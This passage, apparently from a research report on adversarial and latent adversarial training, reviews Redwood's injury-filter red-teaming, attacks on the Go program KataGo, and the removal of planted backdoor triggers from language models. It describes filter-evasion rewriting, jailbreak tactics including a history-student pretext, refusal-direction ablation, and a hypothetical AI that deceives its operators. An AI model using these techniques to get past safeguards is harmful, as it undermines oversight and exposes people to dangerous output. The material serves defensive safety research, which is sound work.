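A comparison with random noise shows how much the search contributes. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on noise is no more accurate than random guessing among the ten categories, while one trained on the generator's images comes within a percentage point of the accuracy of a student trained on real photographs. The method also matched distillation on the original data at labelling every pixel of a street scene.

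Fang and colleagues argue that disagreement on the generator's images is an upper bound on disagreement over all possible images, so lowering the first must lower the second. This holds only if the generator's images are always harder than average, which is not guaranteed. Even then, the bound would apply to the average disagreement over all images, not the maximum. Fang and colleagues add that student and teacher are identical in the ideal outcome, when the generator can no longer tell them apart. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, training stopped well short of that ideal. The teacher's accuracy was 9.8 points higher than the student's, so the teacher was right and the student wrong on at least 9.8% of ordinary test photographs.

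### When the largest disagreements are useless

A generator trained only to maximise disagreement can disrupt the student's training. Fang and colleagues found that if the student learns too slowly, the generator starts to produce "abnormal" images on which the two networks give very different answers. The images then change so drastically from one round to the next that the student cannot converge. To prevent this, they have the generator maximise $\log(1+L)$ instead of the disagreement $L$. The slope of the logarithm is $1/(1+L)$, so at a disagreement of 9 the gradient pushing the generator towards more extreme images is a tenth of its usual size. They recommend the logarithm for labelling pixels but prefer $L$ itself for labelling whole images, where each batch gives too little information to set the slope well.

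Later work describes the same weakness. According to *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021), adversarial generators produce abnormal examples and cover the input space inefficiently. The survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) notes that some generated samples are irrelevant and transfer little knowledge. One cause, according to *Dual Discriminator Adversarial Distillation for Data-free Model Compression* (2021), is that the generator fits its images to the student and ignores the information about the original data in the teacher's stored statistics.

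Training on such an outlier wastes a step if the aim is accuracy on photographs, but an adversary meant to ensure worst-case agreement over all possible images should find exactly this kind of failure. Making the generator less likely to produce it means giving up that guarantee. The sensible compromise is to count a failure only if the system could plausibly have faced the situation, as in Christiano's essay on catastrophes. However, none of these generators can measure plausibility or distinguish a harmful disagreement from a trivial one.

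### Language models

Text is harder to search than images because words are discrete. *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) trained a generator to write texts for distillation without data. The task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The simplest generator only repeated common words, and the adversarial step made the student worse, leaving it at 56.3 percent accuracy. With preliminary training and an extra loss term, the generator wrote varied nonsense, and the student reached 65.1 percent. As with images, meaningless inputs can carry useful information about a teacher. The experiment measured average accuracy on the task.

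Large language models offer another way, since they can write sensible instructions themselves. Lion, a 2023 project that distilled ChatGPT into a much smaller open model, gave ChatGPT several jobs in one loop:

1. The student trains on ChatGPT's answers to a set of instructions.
2. ChatGPT acts as a referee and scores the student's answers against its own. Instructions with a large gap in score count as hard.
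3. ChatGPT writes new instructions that resemble the hard ones, along with some easy ones so that the student does not forget what it knew.
4. The student trains on the answers to the new instructions, and the loop repeats.

This method searches for inputs where student and teacher differ, and it tries only plausible ones. With about 70,000 training examples, the 13-billion-parameter student did better on difficult reasoning benchmarks than Vicuna, another open model trained on ChatGPT's conversations. But those benchmarks measure average performance, and the project did not test how large a gap a thorough search could still find. The search also starts from gaps that have already appeared, so it will probably find more failures of a known kind but miss an isolated one. The referee compares the quality of answers, so it could give equal scores to two answers that recommend opposite things.

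Adversarial on-policy distillation, which appeared in 2025, uses the word "adversarial" in a different sense. In Generative Adversarial Distillation, a method from Microsoft researchers, the student answers a prompt and a second model, the discriminator, tries to tell the student's answer from the teacher's. The student earns a reward for answers that pass as the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps training so that it can still tell the two apart. This requires only the teacher's text, so engineers can use the method when they cannot see the teacher's probabilities or weights. With GPT-5 as the teacher, a student with 14 billion parameters came close to it in average quality on ordinary chat prompts, as judged by an automatic grader.

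The discriminator compares outputs, and nothing in the method looks for bad prompts. In the textbook form of such a game, the objective is

$$\min_S\;\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\log D(x,y)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

where $D(x,y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the teacher wrote answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The maximum runs over discriminators, and the prompts still enter through an average. With the best possible discriminator, the quantity in brackets is $-\ln 4$ on a prompt where student and teacher behave identically, and 0 where their answers never overlap. If the student answers one prompt in a million in a way the teacher never would, the objective therefore rises by at most $10^{-6}\ln 4$, or about 0.0000014. A perfect discriminator would spot the difference at once if somebody showed it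 that prompt, but an adversary would still have to find it.

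## Experiments that search the whole input space

Most of the image searches stay close to known photographs, but a person attacking a real system can send it anything. Two groups of researchers have let the adversary use any input. In Redwood Research's 2022 project, people wrote stories to get past a filter for violent text. In the other group's experiments, programs learned to play Go in whatever way would beat one particular opponent.

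### A filter for injuries

Ziegler and colleagues built a system to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with a fourth sentence that doesn't introduce an injury. A language model trained on fan fiction proposes the new sentence. A second network, the classifier, estimates the probability that this sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another.

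The teacher was a group of human contractors, who labelled each text as injurious, harmless or unsure. The student was the classifier, which trained on those labels with "unsure" counted as injurious. An injury was anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A text also counted as injurious if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

In this project, a catastrophe was an injurious sentence that the classifier let through. Rejecting a harmless sentence did not count, since the language model could easily write another. The project therefore tested one-sided agreement in a setting where rejections do unusually little harm.

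The researchers used this freedom to set a very strict threshold. They asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences to estimate how often readers would prefer the filtered system's sentence to an unfiltered one. A rate of 50 percent would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. They chose the lowest threshold that kept this rate above 48 percent with reasonable confidence, about 0.002. The filter therefore rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a one-in-500 chance of injury. It discarded roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers still preferred the filtered system's output 49 percent of the time.

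The contractors found injuries in 2,447 (2.4 percent) of 100,033 ordinary test sentences. A classifier trained only on ordinary story data missed two of the 2,447.

Turning two misses into a failure rate for the whole system takes some care. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in ten continuations of a battle scene. A test with one sentence per scene will usually find that sentence rejected, whereas the real system keeps drawing until it gets one accepted. Accepted sentences from such scenes should therefore count ten times. If $a_i$ is the share of continuations that the classifier accepts for scene $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the accepted sentence is injurious and 0 otherwise, the estimate over all accepted sentences is

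$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i c_i/a_i}{\sum_i 1/a_i}$$

By this estimate, 0.003 percent of the system's outputs, or about 30 in a million, contained an injury, with a 95 percent confidence interval from zero to 0.007 percent. Ordinary training and a strict threshold had cut the rate about 800-fold before adversarial training began.

### Three ways to attack it

The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds, each with a different method.

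1. **Manual writing.** Contractors wrote their own stories on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a text once its score fell below 0.05, if they believed it was injurious. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. **Automatic paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' texts, and the team kept the versions that the classifier still accepted. Contractors labelled all 12,514 of these, and found that only 21 percent were injurious.
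3. **Tool-assisted rewriting.** Contractors edited a text word by word. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score, and the page highlighted the words with the most influence. This gave 4,904 examples.

The tool partly addresses the problem that text is discrete, because a program can rank the available substitutions and a person can then check that the text still describes an injury.

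After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. They removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

Deliberately attacking the classifier was far more efficient than testing it at random. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier, at a cost of about $8. The team estimated that finding one by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 outputs, at a cost of about $10,000.

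### Twice as long to break

Adversarial training raised the average time for a tool-assisted attack from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The 95 percent interval for the 44-minute average is wide, from 31 to 67 minutes, because there were few successful attacks.

A doubling is a real effect but a small one for a safety measure. It took about 6,000 injurious examples, whereas in Christiano's toy model of search effort each correction doubles the time to the next failure.

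Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the texts that had fooled the others. The final classifier caught most of the texts that had fooled the earlier ones, but the texts that fooled it fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Training had apparently fixed some failures without creating many new ones, and the contractors were now finding failures that had been there from the start.

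The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst attack on the original classifier, a character turned out to have already lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died earlier. But when the researchers used the tool with different tactics from the contractors', they could still get direct descriptions of injury past the final classifier.

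The final classifier did not do measurably better than the original on ordinary sentences. Both missed two of the 2,447 injuries, and the estimated failure rate of 0.002 percent was well within the margin of error. But the test was too small to show whether the classifier had improved. A classifier that misses two injuries on average will miss none about 13.5 percent of the time ($e^{-2}$), so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of improvement.

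The contractors' labels are another limitation. Four of the test sentences got past at least one of the four classifiers, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In another, a character tells a friend that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which might mean the friend had been hurt or drunk. At this level of reliability, much of the remaining disagreement is over cases that careful people would also disagree about.

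### The team's second look

The team later decided that its first announcement had been too positive. The original aim was a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and the result fell well short of that.

A follow-up analysis showed that the classifier had failed to learn its adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99 percent of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, though about two thirds of them were injurious. The team attributed this to the small network and the small number of examples. The attack times could still improve, presumably because the strict filter's threshold was 0.002, so a slight rise in the score of a text just below it was enough for the filter to catch the text.

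One of the researchers also spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by irrelevant words about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave this a 0.10 percent chance of being injurious, so the filter would have let it through. A reader reported that GPT-3 could easily identify the injury when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model. The relevant measure for safety is how long it takes to find a failure in a given model by attacking that model.

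The team's most damaging suspicion about the doubling was that the classifier had mainly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Texts edited word by word to lower a score tend to read oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd texts without getting better at recognising injuries. Both attacks the researchers timed had close counterparts in the training data, so the timings cannot show whether the classifier improved in general or mainly learned the style. The results on ordinary text could have helped settle this, but the test was too small.

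Nor did the team regard the project as a clean negative result, since its own choices might explain the failure. It proposed three changes.

The first was to train on the worst failures. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. Paying them for severity would have produced different data.

The second was to update the model much more often. The team had retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, and many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. Frequent retraining would have stopped each trick from working and forced them to find new ones. After enough rounds, texts that looked like attacks would no longer work, and contractors would have to write failures that resembled ordinary stories.

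The third was to choose catastrophes that require competence. The injury filter could fail because it misunderstood a sentence, and a larger network would have made fewer such mistakes, but this would have revealed little about alignment. The catastrophes that worry the team most, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false data, take great skill to cause, and a system can avoid them by doing nothing. To reproduce these conditions, the researchers suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the language model that writes the stories instead of a filter. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and any model that did fail would have the knowledge it needed to stop.

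### Whether later work tried the remedies

The team did not rerun the injury task with these changes, which would have meant starting almost from scratch, but moved to simpler tasks whose answers a program could check. Other researchers later used the injury data to test latent adversarial training, in which the adversary alters the model's internal activations.

Researchers have since tried more rounds on language models, with automated attackers in place of contractors. Redwood had tried to train a language model as its adversary and failed. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other for three rounds. Under five attacks held out of training, the average harm score of the defender's answers fell from about 0.48 before training to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.12 after successive rounds. Each round reduced the score by roughly half as much as the one before.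 If that pattern continued, the score would level off near 0.07, though three rounds are too few to extrapolate from with any confidence.

*GPT-Red* (2026) ran a longer contest over prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while doing a task. Robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily. But even with more rounds, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, much as Redwood's contractors had. Training each attacker against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied.

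The evidence in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also suggests that defences work best against attacks like those used in training. The study focused mainly on readable attacks. For one model, joint training with an attacker cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, from 45 to 7 percent. The success rate of GCG, which searches for effective token strings whether or not they make sense, fell from 62 to 25 percent.

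These experiments also partly address competent catastrophes, because they produce models that answer or act, and writing useful instructions for a crime requires some knowledge. But such a model can also fail because it does not recognise a disguised request as harmful, which is again a failure of understanding.

### Go as a test of the same idea

Much of the difficulty in the injury project came from relying on people to write the attacks and judge the results. In Go, a program can do both, by playing millions of games against a target and applying the rules to determine who won.

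Go programs are also students in the sense used here. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it, has a network that learns to imitate a tree search, as AlphaGo Zero's does, and also estimates the chance of winning.

KataGo normally runs a new search before each move, guided by the student network, instead of playing from the network alone. The number of "visits" measures the length of this search, and at one visit KataGo plays almost directly from the network. The search also relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so the teacher can share the student's blind spots. A student that copied such a teacher perfectly would still lose. Experiments in Go therefore measure whether the program wins, rather than whether student and teacher agree.

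*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) revealed a large blind spot in the Go program KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary in the "cyclic" attack places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps rating the position as a win, even many moves after it has lost.

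The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, and 72 percent at ten million. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A human expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

The adversary trains by playing against a frozen copy of its target and learns only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it can query the target's network for the target's likely moves in any position, but it has no access to the network's weights. This makes the attack closer to what an outsider could do than the gradient attacks on image classifiers are.

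### Three defences and their new adversaries

Go looks like a favourable setting for building a defence because the programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and an amateur who has seen the cyclic attack can almost always defend against it by capturing the inner group first. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

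KataGo's developer had already started the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from hand-written positions containing the cyclic pattern. The network from December 2023 no longer lost to the original adversary, but a retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Another adversary found the "gift" attack, which exploits a different weakness. It leads KataGo to give away two stones, expecting to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so KataGo loses a large area. The network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed.

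In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attacks to the training games. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent and the gift adversary's from 91 percent to zero. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which makes a larger ring and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Training it from an older adversary took 293 more GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for the network it beat.

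The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If convolution had caused the blind spot, the change should have removed it.

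The table gives the main results. Its last column compares the computing used to train the adversary with that used to train the target.

| Target | Adversary | Target's visits per move | Adversary wins | Adversary's training as share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| No defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
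| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

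Attacks beat every defence, and nearly all the successful ones were variants of the cyclic attack. A person would see these variants as the same trick with stones in slightly different places. The networks had trained on many examples of the trick and learned to handle those particular shapes without learning the general rule.

The nine-round defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the defended one in 66 percent of games. The injury classifier, by contrast, did not get measurably worse on ordinary text.

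### How to read the computing costs

Most of the computing in the denominator of the last column went into teaching the target to play Go, so the low percentages understate how much computing the attacks used relative to the defences. The target of the nine-round defence had used about 28,300 GPU-days in total, including 21,700 for the starting network. In the rounds themselves, the nine attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, 18 times the 282 used by the nine defences.

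Defending against a known attack therefore takes little effort compared with finding a new one. The attacker still has the advantage, because it needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to anticipate all of them.

The nine rounds also show that it is risky to stop testing a defence because one adversary fails. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets unless the targets did very little search. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most, beat every earlier target, including those three. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries probably got stuck refining the first trick they found. The original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so a flat training curve is poor evidence that no attack exists.

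### Go programs since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and trained it on a million games by strong human players. They then had it play the original cyclic adversary 720 times, from openings in which a ring had already formed. The adversary won 24 percent of the games, compared with 70 percent against a purely convolutional network with the same training.

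However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and retraining can make an adversary much stronger. In the earlier study, the original adversary won only 2.5 percent of games against the vision transformer when the transformer searched with 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78 percent, even though the transformer used a much longer search.

KataGo's developers and volunteers have continued to train stronger networks, and the strongest one dates from March 2026. Its rating comes from games against other KataGo networks, which measure average strength and would reveal a shared blind spot only if one of the networks happened to exploit it. The project's published updates include no tests against newly trained adversaries.

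### Failures removed, moved or made costlier

Neither project shows that adversarial training removed a whole class of failures. The Go result is stronger, because the networks already played at a superhuman level and amateurs understand the class of failure. The injury classifier was a small network trained on a few thousand adversarial examples, and a larger network might have done much better.

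Adversarial training eliminated or nearly eliminated specific failures. For example, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. But the nine-round defenders usually still lost a few percent of games to the adversaries they had trained against, which is good for a Go player but not good enough for a system that must never fail.

In both projects, the adversary seems to have moved on to failures that already existed. Texts that fooled the final injury classifier mostly fooled the earlier ones too, and later Go adversaries could generally beat earlier targets. The adversary that discovered the gift attack did badly against older networks, but KataGo's developer found that those networks misjudged the same positions. This is mildly encouraging for the method, since adversarial training could never finish if each repair created a new failure.

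Adversarial training has a less consistent effect on the effort an attack requires. Attacks on the injury classifier took twice as long after training. In Go, the effect depends on how much the target searches. At 256 visits, a separately trained adversary learned to beat the nine-round defender sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, its win rate stalled at 4 percent, while the original adversary's had reached 97 percent. The ninth adversary in the series did much better, but it had trained against every intermediate version of the defender, which an outsider could not normally do.

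The two projects measure how hard it is to find failures in different ways. Redwood timed how long a person took to find one failure, which is the right measure if one failure is a catastrophe. The Go researchers measured the computing needed to win regularly, so an adversary that won one game in a thousand would count as unsuccessful. But their adversaries could adapt over millions of games, so they tested each defence much harder than a few contractors could.

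All these failures are benign in the report's sense. The injury classifier misread sentences and KataGo misjudged positions, but neither was pursuing a goal of its own. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a student that behaves well until it recognises a rare signal. An adversary attacking such a student might find no partial successes to build on.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that finding attacks is the bottleneck for the kind of failure they studied. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training as ways to find attacks faster.

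## Experiments that perturb the student's internal states

An adversary that can change a student's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, can try to put the network directly into the state that a dangerous input would have produced. It does not have to construct the input itself. In the earlier experiments that did require constructing inputs, the Go adversaries needed hundreds of GPU-days to find a losing pattern, and Redwood's contractors had to edit their stories word by word.

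### Flipping the switch

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, describes this as a contest between an "Agent", the model in training, and a "Surgeon". While the Agent processes an ordinary input, the Surgeon sees all the activations and looks for a change, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that makes the Agent's output as bad as possible. Training then adjusts the Agent to behave well despite the change. Jermyn compares these changes to intrusive thoughts: the Surgeon can insert the thought of hurting somebody when the input is harmless, and the Agent should learn not to act on it.

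In the RSA-2048 example, the Surgeon would only have to find the switch that the factors flip. For example, suppose a unit $h$ equals 1 when the input contains a secret 100-bit string and 0 otherwise, and the model gives a harmful answer with probability $\sigma(20h-10)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. On ordinary inputs, this probability is about one in 22,000. An adversary that can only try inputs needs about $2^{99}$ attempts to find the string, while one that can edit $h$ only has to raise it by 0.5 to bring the probability to 50%.

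However, a Surgeon without limits can always make the Agent fail. If the Agent is a language model being trained never to write the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer towards that word, and no training will prevent it. Jermyn suggests keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in any other layer, and capping the size of each change. If the limits are too loose, it is easy to notice because the Agent does badly every time.

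Limits that are too tight are harder to notice. One reader pointed out that a model might use a single very large activation to indicate that the factors of RSA-2048 have appeared. A Surgeon restricted to small changes could not move that activation far enough directly. It would have to change the many activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones.

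Jermyn also thought the method would fail against a model that was already robustly deceptive, since such a model might have scrambled its internal computations. He hoped to start early, when deception probably consists of a part that detects training and a simple switch connected to it. Readers of the proposal doubted that this would be enough, because deception might appear suddenly, without going through a simple stage, or training might favour models whose switches lie just beyond the Surgeon's reach.

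### One update

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at a chosen layer. The part $f_\theta$ turns an input into activations, and the part $g_\theta$ turns activations into an output. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

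where $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct output, $L$ the loss, $\delta_i$ the adversary's change and $\epsilon$ the limit on its size. This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with the change moved from the image to the activations. One update works as follows.

1. Run the early layers on $x_i$ and record the activations.
2. Apply the stepping search of Mądry and colleagues to $\delta_i$, usually for 8 to 16 steps, running only the remaining layers each time and keeping the size of $\delta_i$ within $\epsilon$.
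3. Hold $\delta_i$ fixed and adjust the weights so that the loss falls.

Most of the studies below measure a perturbation's size by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the limit $\epsilon$ applies to all the changes combined. With $\epsilon=2$, the adversary can change one activation by 2 or 10,000 activations by 0.02 each.

Most of the states the adversary can reach correspond to no text. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, a text of 100 tokens has about $10^{1{,}970{,}000}$ possible states at a given layer, but only about $10^{470}$ such texts exist. Casper and colleagues consider the extra states useful because changes that no known input would cause may stand in for failures that nobody has foreseen. They only make sure the perturbed activations stay within the range of values seen in the current batch.

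The adversary can also make a harmless model appear unsafe, because it can produce internal states that no input can. For example, a model that can recognise poisons must represent them somewhere, and a strong enough perturbation of that representation might make it recommend one, although no user's input could cause the same perturbation. Training still penalises the model for this. If the search finds no failures, that does not guarantee that none exist, for the reasons given earlier.

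### Planted triggers

Casper and colleagues tested the method by planting hidden triggers in networks and then trying to remove them without using any example that contained one. They trained the networks further on clean data, using either a latent adversary, an input-level adversary, or random changes to the activations, and compared the results. They also measured resistance to attacks that none of the training had used.

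The image classifier had eight triggers, of which four were small patches pasted onto a photograph and four were natural features already present in some photographs. For each method, the researchers trained with several limits, saved many versions of the network, and plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack. They then measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Both adversaries were compared by how much they improved this area. The latent adversary's improvement was 68 percent larger than the input-level adversary's for both unfamiliar attacks and patch triggers, and 1.5 percent larger for natural features. Input-level training often made the network more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks than before.

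The gains nearly disappeared on text. The classifier's training data was Redwood's injury data plus eight triggers, each a mislabelled example repeated 250 times. The latent adversary's advantage over the input-level adversary was 1.1 percent against Redwood's human-written attacks and 1.0 percent for removing triggers. The input-level adversary altered token embeddings to avoid searching over words, so it too could reach states that match no text. The latent adversary worked only three layers deeper, which may explain why the results were so similar.

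The third task used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it first on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text in which eight keywords each triggered a nonsense reply, and then on desirable text alone. They repeated this with the same keywords on a second public dataset. On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, training with the latent adversary removed the triggers better than training with the input-level one. On BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled harmful or harmless, the input-level adversary did better. A developer who didn't know the keywords could not have predicted which adversary would work better.

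Under some settings, the extra training made the model more likely to respond to the triggers with the nonsense replies. This happened with the latent adversary, the input-level adversary and random changes, so the adversaries cannot fully explain it. Other researchers had already found that ordinary adversarial training can strengthen a hidden trigger.

A further weakness is that Casper and colleagues chose the layer to perturb by trying several and keeping the one that gave high accuracy on both clean and attacked data. Someone looking for an unknown trigger cannot measure whether training has removed it, so they cannot choose the layer or the stopping point this way. The researchers acknowledge that the method is less predictable than input-level training, takes more effort to configure, and offers no principled way to set $\epsilon$.

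### Aiming at a known kind of failure

The adversary so far only tries to raise the loss, and in a language model the quickest way to do that may be to make the output incoherent. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give it a target. For each prompt $x_i$ they have a harmless reply $y_i$ and a harmful one $\tilde y_i$, and the adversary looks for

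$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then trains to give the harmless reply with $\delta_i$ in place.

The model with the 100-bit trigger shows why a target helps. At $h=0$, the probability $p$ of a harmful answer is tiny. An untargeted adversary raises $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope along $h$ is $20p$, or about 0.0009, so almost any other change that disturbs the output will have a larger slope. A targeted adversary lowers $-\log p$, whose slope along $h$ has magnitude $20(1-p)$, or almost 20, so the switch is easy to find.

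Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers of the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt. They tried the method on five language models in which other researchers had planted triggers. Each model normally gave harmless answers but complied with harmful requests when a certain keyword appeared. A separate network scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones.

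The comparison method was direct preference optimisation, a common form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. The table gives scores for four of the models when training used no information about the keyword.

| Keyword | Before repair, keyword present | Ordinary fine-tuning, keyword present | With latent adversary, keyword present | With latent adversary, keyword absent |
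|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

For the remaining model, whose keyword was "CalatheaOrnata", ordinary fine-tuning embedded the trigger more deeply and left the score at −12.7. When the researchers added an earlier testing team's approximate guesses at the keyword, the latent adversary raised the score to 2.4, but ordinary fine-tuning still left it at −12.7.

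This is the strongest evidence that searching inside a network can find failures that a search over inputs would miss. Sheshadri and colleagues overstate the result when they suggest that the method solves the problem of models with hidden triggers, because the keyword still lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points in three of the models in the table and by 3.9 points in the ILoveAppleJuice model. The adversary was also aimed at roughly the right behavior, using harmful answers from a separate dataset. An adversary aimed at bomb instructions might never affect the mechanism behind a trigger that makes a model miscalculate drug doses.

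### Jailbreaks and relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their latent adversary as a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. They combined refusal training with both the latent adversary and an adversary that alters token representations, and compared the result with R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial strings of real tokens. On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of safety and usefulness, while using less than 1/700 as many passes through the network and about 1/36 of the GPU time.

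The researchers did not run R2D2 on the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The most effective attack on that model wrote the first words of its answer. It succeeded 49 percent of the time against the original model, 14 percent after refusal training and 7 percent after the combined training. Some successes may be errors by the automatic grader, which sometimes flagged harmless answers. But the researchers also got past the trained model by posing as a history student asking how people made Molotov cocktails.

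The team also used the method for unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. One standard unlearning method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 62.5 to 37.4 percent. Adding the latent adversary lowered it to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. The score rose to 63.0 percent for the model trained without the latent adversary and to 55.4 percent for the model trained with it. Averaged over two unlearning methods and two subjects, retraining recovered 74.7 percent of the lost score without the latent adversary and 59.9 percent with it.

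So the method hides knowledge more deeply without removing most of it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuits behind bad behaviour. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended noticeably on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

### What the training changes

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions after untargeted latent adversarial training, and analysed how its activations differed within each pair. The two leading directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in these differences, compared with 54 percent in the original model and 49 percent in a model trained with perturbed token representations. The representation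 of refusal had become more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the training to spread it out.

A concentrated representation is easier to remove. If $\hat r$ is a unit vector along the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions, an attacker with the model's weights can replace every activation $x$ by

$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

which deletes whatever the model records along that direction. After this deletion, the model from latent adversarial training refused 16.9 percent of 520 harmful requests. The original refused 20.4 percent, and the model trained with perturbed token representations 38.1 percent. The gap between 16.9 and 20.4 percent is within the margin of error. But the latent adversary had spent its training altering activations, so one might have expected its model to resist this attack best.

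The trained model held up better against directions computed from the original model, which are similar to an attack developed on one system and used on another. It was weak only against attacks designed specifically for it. The study perturbed one layer of one model, so other configurations might not have this weakness.

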